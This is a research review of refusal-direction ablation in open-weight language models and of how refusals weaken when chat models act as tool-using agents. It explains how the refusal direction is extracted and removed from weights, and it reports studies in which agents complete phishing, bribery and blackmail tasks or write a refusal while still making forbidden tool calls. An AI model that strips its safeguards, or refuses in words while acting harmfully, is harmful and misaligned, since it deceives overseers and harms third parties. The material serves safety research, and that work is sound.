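# Refusal-direction ablation in language-model agents carrying out multi-step harmful tasks

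## What refusal ablation is, and what it means for an agent to refuse

Refusal ablation changes a language model's internal activations to remove most of its refusals. Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. In 2024 researchers found that in many open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) refusal depends heavily on a single direction in the activations, and that a model without this direction answers most of the requests it used to refuse. They showed this in chat, where a model can only write. Developers now also run such models as agents, which work in a loop where they can call tools such as a mailbox, a browser or a file system, read the results and act again. Ablation may affect an agent more or less than a chatbot, and finding out requires a clear definition of refusal for a model that can act as well as write.

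### The residual stream and the decision position

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. The vector starts out as a fixed encoding of the token. Every layer then reads it and adds to it twice. First an attention component brings in information from earlier positions, and then a small feed-forward network (MLP) processes the position on its own:

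x̃ = x + Attention(x and the earlier positions)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Each layer only adds to the vector, so what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

The most important position here is the decision position, the last token before the model begins its reply or tool call. By then the model has processed the whole request and has written nothing. The likelihood of a refusal can already be estimated at this point, because chat models tend to open their refusals in the same way every time. Refusals by Google's early Gemma models, for instance, generally begin with the token "I", from "I cannot", so the probability of that token at the decision position is a usable estimate of how likely a refusal is.

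### Finding the direction and removing it

The method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, averaged the residual-stream vectors for each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

The length of r is the distance between the two averages, and its direction is the direction in which they differ. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂ = r / ‖r‖, which keeps only the direction.

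This calculation gives a different vector for every layer and for every token position after the instruction, so it yields many candidates. Plenty of them may have little to do with refusing. Harmful and harmless instructions also differ in topic, tone and vocabulary, and a difference of averages picks up all of it. Arditi and colleagues therefore tested the candidates on held-out instructions. A good candidate lowers refusal of harmful instructions when removed and causes refusal of harmless ones when added. It also has to leave the model's behaviour on harmless instructions nearly unchanged when removed. For this last test they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

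KL(p, q) = Σ p · log(p / q)

Here the two distributions are the next-token probabilities with and without the ablation. The divergence is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. If ablating a candidate causes a high divergence on harmless prompts, the candidate carries something the model needs for ordinary work, and a model that stops refusing without it may simply be broken. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that in many models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, most candidates were unusable because their side effects were too large.

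Ablation then removes the chosen direction from every residual-stream vector x, at every layer and every position:

x' = x − (r̂·x) r̂

The dot product r̂·x measures how much of x lies along r̂, and the formula subtracts that part from x. For example, in two dimensions, let r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let x = (5, 10). Then r̂·x = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. Subtracting 11 times r̂, which is (6.6, 8.8), leaves x' = (−1.6, 1.2). This vector has no component along r̂, since 0.6 × (−1.6) + 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.

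A second input, with the vector (−1, 2), has a component of 1 along r̂, and removing that component also gives (−1.6, 1.2). The two inputs differed only in their components along r̂, so the model can't distinguish them after ablation. In a real model, with thousands of dimensions, two requests almost always differ in other directions too, so an ablated model may still carry information about harm in those directions. Steering is the opposite intervention, in which researchers add a multiple of the direction. For example, adding 10 times r̂ to (−1, 2) gives (5, 10).

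There is an equivalent edit to the weights. Each matrix W that writes into the residual stream becomes

W' = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

after which it can no longer write anything along r̂. The stream is a sum of such contributions, and a sum of vectors with no component along r̂ has none either. Arditi and colleagues prove that the edited model computes the same thing as the model with run-time ablation, so results for one hold for the other. The practical difference is that an edited model is an ordinary file that people can copy and share. Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024), in *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, counted 771 models on the hosting site Hugging Face whose names carried the suffix "abliterated", the community's word for this edit.

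Careful experiments include a control that applies the same intervention along a random direction. If refusals fall just as much under the control, the original intervention has merely disrupted the model.

### What ablation did to chat models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families. The models had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and are now several generations old. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablation cut the refusal rates sharply and produced answers that a separate safety classifier judged unsafe. Adding r raised refusal rates on 100 harmless instructions. A steered Gemma model refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

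They also ran part of the set on 159 behaviours from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The figures below are the percentage of behaviours for which the model produced the harmful content. A system prompt is the standing instruction a developer places before the user's message.

| Model | Unmodified, default system prompt | Ablated, default system prompt | Ablated, no system prompt |
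|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The default Llama-2 system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, and with that prompt the ablated 70B model produced harmful content on fewer than one behaviour in twenty. So a written instruction could still limit harmful output after the refusal direction was ablated. The same prompt barely affected the ablated Qwen models, which produced harmful content on 75.5% of behaviours for the 7B model and 78.0% for the 14B, so the prompt's wording alone doesn't explain the Llama-2 result. Across 12 system prompts, the ablated Llama-2 7B averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, compared with 76.7% and 5.9 points for Qwen 7B. Agents typically run under a long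 system prompt that describes their tools and their job, so this sensitivity probably matters more for them than it did in chat.

Ablation lowered the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by less than one percentage point on average. The largest exception was Qwen 7B, which fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores on TruthfulQA, which covers misconceptions and conspiracy theories, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. All of these are short question-and-answer tests, so they don't measure whether an ablated model still performs well over a long chain of tool calls.

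Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof. They call the direction a refusal direction because of what it does, but say it could equally represent "harm" or "danger". This uncertainty about what the direction represents becomes important when the model uses tools.

In a newer replication, the preprint *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction from each of five more recent models, with mixed results. In chat, ablation lowered refusal of harmful prompts in Command R 7B and, more weakly, in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, but raised it in Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 27B. Gupta and colleagues chose the layer where the two averages were furthest apart and applied the KL check only afterwards. Only the direction for Command R passed, so the original procedure would have discarded all the directions that gave weak or reversed results. Those results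 are therefore weaker evidence against the original finding than they appear, but they do show that a model's "refusal direction" depends partly on the method used to find it.

Later studies also dispute that there is only one refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by optimisation and found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. They also found independent directions. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together produced more harmful answers than removing the single difference-of-averages direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models, including refusals of requests that were unsafe, beyond the model's abilities or missing information. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them had much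 the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and benign prompts. Ablating the safety direction was more selective. Safety refusals collapsed, but the model still declined roughly 30–50% of the requests that warranted refusal for other reasons. A refusal that survives ablation of one direction may therefore depend on another.

### The agent loop

A tool call is structured output that names a function and its arguments. The model writes the call, and surrounding software executes the function. Lermen and colleagues built a simple version of the loop. The model first receives a system message describing the available tools and the format for calling them, then the task. At each step, the model writes a call, and the software runs it and adds the output to the conversation for the model to use in the next step. The run ends when the model calls a special tool that delivers its final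 answer.

In a harmless example, a user asks the model to find the signing date of an agreement somewhere in a folder and mail it to a colleague. The model makes four calls, in which it lists the folder, opens a file, sends a message and reports that it has finished. The first three return file names, the file's text and a confirmation. Each call begins at its own decision position. At the first, the model has only the instruction. At the third, the residual stream also reflects the two earlier calls and their outputs, including text that someone other than the user wrote. A single chat answer has one decision position, and the model has the whole request when it reaches it. Ablation applies at every step, but what the direction would have contributed may differ from step to step.

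Much of the recent research studies less than this full loop. Gupta and colleagues define an agent as a chat model that has a set of tools in its context and can reply with either text or a call, with no planning module or memory. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, also a preprint, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) give the model one web-retrieval tool and a fixed address, and test whether it calls the tool, a decision it makes before seeing the page. Designs like these isolate the first decision and allow an exact comparison between the chat setting (a request for a written answer) and the tool setting (the same request with tools the model can call). Their findings about the first call may not hold for later calls.

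### What counts as a refusal when a model can act

In chat, a response that declines a request usually doesn't also fulfill it, but it can. Arditi and colleagues print a completion from an ablated Qwen 72B that begins by stating that it cannot help with illegal activities and then helps. A scoring method that looks for refusal phrases would count this completion as a refusal.

Models with tools routinely refuse in text while still making the call. Across seven open-weight models, Nawal and colleagues found that a written refusal accompanied 33.6% of the calls made on harmful requests. Somebody who saw only the text would take these for refusals. The calls in that experiment only fetched a web page, so they did little harm themselves, but if the tool sent payments, the written refusal would not prevent the harm. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues score text and calls separately. They count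 a response as a verbal refusal only if it contains text that declines, so an empty response or a bare tool call does not qualify. They also check the function name and arguments of each call against 20 fixed rules, which flag it as unsafe if, for example, it requests protected data or leaves out a required authorisation.

An agent's refusal prevents the harmful action only if the agent withholds the tool call, but a low call rate can overstate how safely a model responds. Of the models that Nawal and colleagues tested, Mistral 7B made the fewest calls, on 7.8% of harmful requests. When it made no call, however, it gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge 64.5% of the time, so it either called the tool or answered harmfully on 67.2% of all harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B called the tool on 70.3% of harmful requests and never answered harmfully without a call. A low call rate can also arise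 partly because a model uses tools less in general. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, Command R made a call on 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, but it made calls on only 40% of benign requests, against 83% for Llama 3.1 70B. Comparing harmful requests with matched benign ones helps show whether a model is withholding calls because of the harmful content. When Nawal and colleagues asked for a plain summary of the same web page, all seven models called the tool at least 95% of the time, so the withheld calls in their experiment do reflect the harmful request.

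An agent can also stop midway, after some steps have taken effect. Final answers don't reliably show this. Lermen and colleagues judged refusals only from final outputs, and they note that a model may have refused earlier in the conversation. Under that method, an agent that objects at the second step and then carries on would count as compliant, while one that declines only after completing three harmful steps would count as having refused, even though it had already done part of the damage.

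Finally, an agent can fail because it lacks skill. It may write a malformed call, lose track of the task or misread an output. The harm doesn't occur, but the agent hasn't refused. This distinction is essential for ablation because removing refusals adds no skill, so an ablated agent that completes half of its harmful tasks may have refused none of them. A reply's wording doesn't always show whether the agent refused, because "I can't do that" can refer to a policy or a missing ability. Nawal and colleagues exclude replies about missing ability when they estimate a direction for written refusal, which seems right given Joad and colleagues' findings about separate directions.

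### Three accounts of what ablation should do to an agent

The simplest account is that the same mechanism controls refusal in chat and tool use. The model declines when its activation along the refusal direction is high enough, whatever form its output would have taken. The chat results suggest this, and so does a study of languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that a direction extracted from English prompts also removes refusals in other languages, and that directions extracted from German, Chinese or Thai work just as broadly, with compliance near or above 90% in the three models tested. Switching from prose to tool calls may also make little difference, though the analogy is loose because the output in every language is still an answer in prose. On this account, ablating the chat direction should remove an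 agent's refusals about as thoroughly as a chatbot's. Where an agent refuses less than a chatbot even before ablation, the signal along the direction should be weaker at the agent's decision position, and restoring it should bring back safe behaviour.

A second account holds that a model recognises harm in the same way in chat and when using tools, but that the step from recognition to refusal differs. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) argue for a version of this in another preprint, *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They argue that harmfulness stays readable in the activations when a model has tools, but that the model needs a stronger harm signal before it refuses. They build on earlier evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately. If they are right, removing a direction tied to refusal in chat should affect chat refusals most and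 could have a weaker or less predictable effect on tool calls. The harm signal should survive, so an agent may carry out a task that its activations still represent as harmful.

These two accounts are hard to tell apart because researchers use one name for different directions. Arditi and colleagues compute their direction, r, by comparing harmful with harmless instructions. Rodríguez and colleagues call that a harm direction, and keep "refusal direction" for a comparison between harmful requests the model refused and harmful requests it complied with. Gupta and colleagues computed both kinds and found cosine similarities of 0.69 to 0.86 across five models, where 1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones, so the two overlap heavily but not completely. The first account predicts that ablating the harmful-versus-harmless direction will reduce refusals in both settings. The second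 can also explain that result, since the ablation may have removed the recognition of harm that both settings depend on. Estimating directions in each setting separately and testing each one in the other would give better evidence.

The third account is that there is no single gate to remove, because whether an agent does harm depends on judgments it makes throughout the task. Lermen and colleagues give the example of a remote worker who is sorting out a company's taxes and discovers that the revenue came from illegal activity. The original instruction was unobjectionable, so the worker would have to decide to stop partway through the job, because of what they found. Lermen and colleagues suspect that current safety training doesn't cover such choices. If this account is right, ablation should remove the refusals an agent makes on reading an openly harmful instruction, but change much less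 where the harm emerges later. Some unsafe calls should also have little to do with the refusal direction, as when an agent leaves out an authorisation because it is careless about the rules. So far this account rests more on argument than on measurement.

Each account could be right about some refusals. A shared gate might control refusals of blunt requests to commit a crime, while later judgments control the rest, and this may well vary between models.

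Ablation can only remove refusals that the unmodified agent would have made, so it can have little effect on an agent that rarely refuses. In the first published experiment on an ablated agent, Lermen and colleagues found that unmodified Llama 3.1 70B refused all 28 harmful tasks as chat requests but only 7 of the 28 when it had tools, so ablation could remove at most 7 refusals. Mistral-Nemo 12B, one of the models in the web-retrieval experiment, already called the tool on 89.9% of harmful requests, so any intervention could add calls on only about 10%. A small effect in an agent may therefore mean that the direction has little control over tool calls, or only that the agent rarely refused before ablation. Rare refusals also make it harder to find a direction, because the comparison between refused and accepted requests needs enough of both. Rodríguez and colleagues leave out the refusal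 direction for any setting in which a model supplies too few examples of either.

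## How refusals weaken when a chat model is given tools

Most chat models refuse fewer harmful requests once they can call tools, even when nobody has altered their activations. Ablation therefore has fewer refusals to remove in an agent. The refusal rate falls by a few percentage points in some models and almost to zero in others, and some of that variation comes from how researchers count refusals.

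### Early agent benchmarks

*AgentHarm* (2024), by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, is a benchmark of malicious requests that take an agent several tool calls to carry out. The tools are simple stand-ins for real ones. Grading functions check the agent's actions against each task's criteria, and the harm score is the fraction met, so an agent needs skill as well as willingness to score high. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Mistral Large 2 reached a harm score of 82.2% on direct requests, without any jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals).

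An agent's harm score doesn't show what the same model would have refused in chat. Kumar, Lau and colleagues compared the two settings using 100 harmful behaviours and a browser agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to the survey, their attack success rate was 12% in chat, 74% when the browser agent received a direct request, and 100% when they combined several attacks. The survey also describes similar results for other kinds of agent. Chiang and colleagues found that a web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although its underlying model refused them all. Saha and colleagues found that turning a model into a coding agent multiplied the success rate of attacks by 1.6 on average.

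These comparisons show that refusals drop but not why, because a browser agent differs from a chatbot in more than having tools. It also has a different system prompt, reads different text and receives differently worded instructions. The fall in refusals that Lermen and colleagues saw in Llama 3.1 70B can't be explained for the same reason.

### Adding the tools step by step

Rodríguez and colleagues separated some of these changes. They took the harmful requests from AgentHarm, left out those that hint at a particular tool, and gave the rest to eight open-weight models under five conditions:

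- In the chat condition, the model has a plain assistant prompt and no tools, and the instructions ask for an answer in prose.
- In the agentic-wording condition, the system prompt describes an autonomous assistant whose tools carry out real actions. It urges the model to call tools rather than describe the steps, and to use its own judgment about which requests to carry out. There are still no tools.
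- In the first visible-tools condition, the model can see seven general tools, such as email, payments and code execution, along with the functions the request needs. The instructions still ask for prose, and the system prompt no longer urges the model to make calls.
- The second visible-tools condition is identical except that the system prompt urges calls again.
- In the action condition, the system prompt urges calls and the instructions ask the model to carry out the request with the tools.

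The researchers wrote three versions of each instruction and sampled eight responses to each. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Chat | Agentic wording | Tools visible, no urging | Tools visible, urging | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
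| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

All eight models refused less when acting than when chatting, with drops ranging from 15.5 points (Gemma 4 12B) to 84.4 points (Llama 3.1 8B). Agentic wording alone had little effect, since the change was too small to distinguish from zero in five models, and two of the other three refused more. Making tools visible lowered refusal in all eight, even though the instructions still asked for prose.

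Llama 3.1 8B shows how the drop divides up. Its refusal rate fell by 0.844 in total. With tools visible and a system prompt that urged calls, it had already fallen by 0.545, and without the urging by 0.389:

0.545 / 0.844 ≈ 65%

0.389 / 0.844 ≈ 46%

Roughly half to two-thirds of the drop occurred before anyone asked the model to act. Urging the model to act accounts for the difference between the two figures, about 16 percentage points of refusal. The agentic-wording condition included the same urging, but refusal didn't fall, so urging seems to matter mainly when the model has tools to call.

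The drop in refusals breaks down differently in the other models. Visible tools with urging account for 88% of the final drop in Llama 3.1 70B, where the instruction to act added little, but only 35% in Qwen3 32B, where most of the drop came with that instruction.

Chat refusal rates are a poor guide to how models differ in the action condition. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 31B were about two points apart in chat but 38 points apart in the action condition.

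Rodríguez and colleagues also ran a smaller replication on 250 scenarios derived from PrivacyLens, a dataset about handling other people's private information. They used only a chat condition and an action condition, with the same system prompt in both, which rules out a change of system prompt as the cause. The prompt told the model not to disclose private information about third parties to unauthorised recipients, and the user then asked it to disclose such information. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99.6% of these requests in chat and 0.4% with tools. Qwen3 8B's refusal rate fell from 86.4% to zero, while the rates for the two Gemma 4 models fell by only 8 and 11 percentage points. The fall for gpt-oss, from 34.0% to 29.6%, was within the margin of error, but its refusal rate in chat was already low, so it had less room to fall.

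The refusals that remain in the tool setting also seem easier to break than those in chat. For seven of the models, Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that the model refused both in chat and with tools, and ran an automated search for added text that would make it comply. With the same small search budget in each setting, they broke 92% of Qwen3 32B's refusals in the tool setting and 8% in chat. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 100% and 0%. The search was much less successful on the Gemma 4 models, breaking at most 25% of refusals in the tool setting and none in chat. Each model's result rests on only 8 to 12 requests, and the search aimed for a different output in each setting, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

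### How much of the drop comes from scoring

In the two conditions without tools, a safety classifier judged the model's written answer. In the three conditions with tools, software checked whether the model had called the functions the request needed. Refusal first falls sharply when tools are added, which is also when the scoring method changes.

This change could bias the result in either direction. The description of the scoring implies that responses without a relevant tool call count as refusals. If so, a model that could see the tools but followed the instruction to write prose would count as refusing even if its prose was harmful. The drop in refusals when tools are visible would then come entirely from models that made calls despite being told to write prose, and the true drop could be larger than the table shows.

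The chat condition introduces the opposite bias. AgentHarm requests ask for actions, so a model without tools may decline because it can't perform them. Rodríguez and colleagues excluded refusals that cited only a missing ability, but many refusals gave no reason. In chat, Llama 3.1 8B declined 65.0% of harmful requests without giving a reason, and Llama 3.1 70B did so for 71.4%. Some of these refusals were probably due to missing ability, since the eight models also declined between 23% and 61% of benign requests in chat, counted the same way.

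A strict check counts only the chat refusals that explicitly mention harm. For Llama 3.1 8B this leaves 29.0%, against 9.6% in the action condition, so the drop shrinks from 84 points to 19. For Qwen3 32B it shrinks from 67 points to 24. For Llama 3.1 70B the difference reverses, with refusals at 17.7% in chat and 60.7% with tools. The check is almost certainly too strict, because models often refuse on safety grounds with a bare "I can't help with that", and because it doesn't filter the tool refusals in the same way. Still, it makes the two largest drops in the table among the least certain. In Qwen3 8B, gpt-oss and both Gemma 4 models, nearly all chat refusals mention harm, and drops of 15 to 42 points remain.

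The finding that agentic wording has little effect on refusals also needs a caveat, because models may decline requests for lack of tools rather than for safety. When the system prompt falsely described Llama 3.1 70B as having tools, the share of benign requests it declined rose from 25% to 66%. Its higher refusal rate on harmful requests under the same prompt therefore probably doesn't reflect extra caution. In other models too, refusals for lack of tools could have hidden some weakening of safety refusals.

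Refusals may also drop because harmful tasks look innocuous one step at a time. In an example from Rodríguez and colleagues, Qwen3 32B refused a chat request to arrange a drug hand-off. When given tools, it searched for hotels, looked up the clients' addresses and wrote to each of them. A hotel search is harmless in itself, but it is one of the actions that count as compliance with this request. If the test ends after one response, an agent could therefore count as compliant even if it would have stopped after the search, before contacting anyone.

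To check whether stopping after a single response affected the refusal rates, Rodríguez and colleagues let the models run each task to its end and counted the runs that finished in a refusal. This time they included the requests that hint at a tool. The rates differed from the single-response rates by 6.3 points on average, with four models higher and four lower, so stopping early doesn't seem to distort the overall picture much. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 7.5% of requests in a single response and 31.6% over the full task. It may have begun some tasks and then declined, although the prompt format also differed between the two tests. Llama had the lowest refusal rate of the eight models in the action condition, but it was also the least capable agent, so the harm it did was comparatively limited. When it called a harmful function, it met every criterion for the task in only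 5.9% of runs, compared with 59.4% for Gemma 4 31B.

### Unsafe calls on requests that the model refused in chat

Average refusal rates don't show whether a model reversed itself on the same request. Gupta and colleagues measure this with what they call conditioned divergence. They give each request to the model in chat and again with tools, keep only the requests it refused in chat, and calculate how many of those led to an unsafe call:

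conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (requests refused in chat)

Each model received 384 harmful requests, set in finance, healthcare, education and law. Qwen3 14B refused about 289 of them in chat but made an unsafe tool call on about 150 of those, a divergence of 51.9%. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column comes from prompts that added jailbreak-style pressure.

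| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, ordinary prompt | Divergence, ordinary prompt | Divergence, added pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3 | 54.4 | 51.9 | 65.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5 | 35.4 | 28.7 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 | 28.9 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3 | 17.2 | 13.2 | 10.7 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

Jailbreak-style pressure made little difference in three of the five models, so most of the divergence doesn't depend on it. The table's rates imply that Qwen3 14B made unsafe calls on about 62% of the requests it did not refuse in chat, compared with 52% of those it refused. A refusal in chat therefore did little to predict what this model would do with tools. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures are about 48% and 23%, so its chat refusals carried over to tool use to some extent.

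The Llama figures need some caution. Gupta and colleagues report that in the baseline runs for a later experiment, unmodified Llama 3.1 70B made unsafe tool calls on 61% of 300 harmful prompts, about twice the rate in their main results. The other four models stayed within about five percentage points of their main results.

A more general weakness is that the requests are worded differently in the two settings. The tool versions name specific tools to use, and the chat versions don't mention tools. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the effect to the tools alone. Rodríguez and colleagues kept the original request unchanged and varied only the instructions around it, so their experiment is better evidence that the tools matter.

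Some of the unsafe calls may also have been careless rather than deliberately harmful, since the rules flag calls that omit an authorisation. But carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the same rules flagged only 1.4–3.4% of runs on benign requests.

Safety instructions in the system prompt reduced divergence in every model, but by very different proportions. Compared with a neutral prompt, they cut it from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B, from 37% to 11% in Llama 3.1 70B, and from 63% to 39% in Qwen3 14B.

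### Refusing in words while making the call

In the web-retrieval experiment by Nawal and colleagues, models wrote a refusal alongside about a third of their tool calls on harmful requests. The share was 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo 12B, 43.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 11.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and zero for Mistral 7B.

In another preprint, *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found the same behaviour in six frontier models. They built scenarios in six regulated areas, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law, and gave the models mock tools that returned planted personal data. In each area, five of the seven harmful scenarios used a jailbreak technique and the other two were plain requests. They used fixed rules to identify forbidden tool calls and text patterns to check whether the model's final message was a refusal.

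Under a system prompt that encouraged tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused in its final message in 266 runs, but in 211 of them (79.3%) it had also made a forbidden tool call. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the same prompt was 7.2%. A system prompt with explicit safety instructions lowered the rates to between 1.0% (Claude) and 31.3% (DeepSeek V3.2), but the six models still made forbidden calls in 219 runs that ended in a refusal.

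Cartagena and Teixeira made tools available in every run and compared what the model wrote with the tool calls it made in the same run. Gupta and colleagues misdescribe the study as comparing a chat version and a tool version of each request. The results show that a written refusal is a poor sign that an agent withheld the action, but not how much less a model refuses with tools than in chat.

Some of these runs may also have a more innocent explanation. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the message after the last call, so a model could have looked up the records, seen what they contained and then declined to hand them over. Most of the 219 runs involved a single forbidden call, which fits either explanation. They argue that the lookup is itself the violation, because in a real system the query reaches the database whatever the model does afterwards. That's reasonable for protected records,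 but looking them up and then refusing to share them is still less serious than disclosing them.

The retrieval experiment is less open to this explanation. Nawal and colleagues counted refusals that appeared in the same turn as the tool call, which suggests that the model hadn't yet read the page when it declined. The model's text and its tool call therefore do sometimes conflict when it decides, at least in the smaller open-weight models they tested.

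### Differences between frontier models

The frontier models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested in February 2026 differed widely in how often they avoided forbidden tool calls. The table shows the percentage of runs on harmful scenarios in which each model made no forbidden call, under three system prompts.

| Model | Neutral | Safety instructions | Encourages tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
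| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |

Much of Claude's lead comes from using tools less. Under the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11–24%. Not calling a tool may be how Claude refuses. None of its 648 control runs on legitimate requests broke a rule, but a run with no calls would also pass, so this doesn't show how readily Claude calls tools when the request is harmless.

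DeepSeek unexpectedly made fewer forbidden calls when the prompt encouraged tool use, and the explanation is similar. Its average number of calls per run fell from 3.4 to 1.8 under that prompt, for reasons that Cartagena and Teixeira couldn't identify. The rules also raised the most false alarms on DeepSeek, flagging 14.2% of its runs on legitimate requests, compared with at most 4.5% for any other model.

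The scenarios are also harsher than plain requests, since most include a jailbreak, and in four of the six areas any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counts as forbidden. GPT-5.2's rate of 31% therefore doesn't mean it would carry out 69% of ordinary harmful requests. Nawal and colleagues tested three closed models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, using direct requests without jailbreaks. The models called the retrieval tool on only 21–44% of harmful requests, compared with 93–99% of requests to summarise the same pages. Models might comply with harmful requests even less often when the tool sends money or deletes files.

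Nawal and colleagues also tested what determines whether a model calls a tool. They split 147 harmful requests into a topic, the operation the user wants performed and a detail such as "step by step", then replaced or removed each part separately. Making the operation neutral raised the call rate by an average of 19 points across the seven open-weight models, compared with 8 points for the topic and 7 for the detail. In the three closed models, the effect of the operation was 23 to 51 points. The rewritten requests also differ in vocabulary and sometimes read less naturally, so the 19 points don't measure sensitivity to harm alone. Still, the requested operation does affect whether most of these models call a tool. Mistral 7B, the exception, called the tool slightly less often when the operation was neutral.

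## The Llama 3.1 experiment: ablating refusal in a tool-using agent

In October 2024, Lermen and colleagues released a short preprint, which they also presented as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop. It followed a smaller test of ablated agents that Lermen had described in a forum post that May. They wanted to know whether an edit derived from chat prompts would also stop a model from refusing when it acts through tools. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, open-weight models that Meta had trained to call tools, before and after ablation.

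### The agents and the tasks

Lermen and colleagues found each model's refusal direction using Arditi and colleagues' method and removed it from the weights. Arditi and colleagues designed the method for refusals in chat, so any effect on an agent would have to carry over from that setting.

Each agent ran in a loop of tool calls and outputs. After every output, the software prompted the model to write down how the result fitted its plan before continuing. The agents could send and read email, make cryptocurrency payments, and list, read, edit or delete files. These tools were simulated, so the agents sent no real payments or messages, but their search engine and text browser used the real internet.

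Most of the 28 harmful tasks involve deceiving or pressuring someone, as in phishing, blackmail, harassment, defamation, and talking people out of voting or vaccination. Others require the agent to take credentials or private information from someone's files, buy illegal goods, pay a bribe, or arrange violence. The 24 benign tasks use the same kinds of tools to look up current events, find facts in documents, or ask a charity for its payment address and send a donation.

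In the bribery task, for example, the agent mails an offer to a simulated official, reads a scripted reply, and pays if the reply is positive. In the reply, the official asks for the money first. In the step that Lermen and colleagues print, the model wrote that this was only a conditional acceptance but sent the payment anyway. The task takes several calls and requires the model to interpret the reply, but the harm is already clear from the opening instruction.

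Lermen and colleagues judged success in three ways. For some tasks, software checked the end state, such as whether a wallet had received the right amount. For others, it looked for a known string, such as a password, in the agent's final answer. They also asked the agent whether it had succeeded. The bribery task combined an end-state check with the agent's own report, but some tasks relied on the report alone, and Lermen and colleagues don't report how many. A run counted as a refusal if the agent gave no final answer or ended with a message declining the task.

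### Results

In chat, both models refused all 28 harmful requests. So did the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, which Lermen and colleagues did not test as an agent. The table shows how the two smaller models performed with tools on 28 harmful and 24 benign tasks.

| Model | Harmful: completed | Harmful: refused | Harmful: failed without refusing | Benign: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, unmodified | 18 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
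| 70B, ablated | 26 | 0 | 2 | 19 |
| 8B, unmodified | 18 | 3 | 7 | 22 |
| 8B, ablated | 26 | 0 | 2 | 19 |

Lermen and colleagues write in the main text that "refusals and other failures" fell to 2 of 28 after ablation. The appendix lists refusals separately from other failures and shows no refusals, so both remaining cases were other failures.

The unedited 70B model's refusals fell from 28 without tools to 7 with them, so ablation had only 7 left to remove. The unedited 8B model's refusals fell from 28 to 3.

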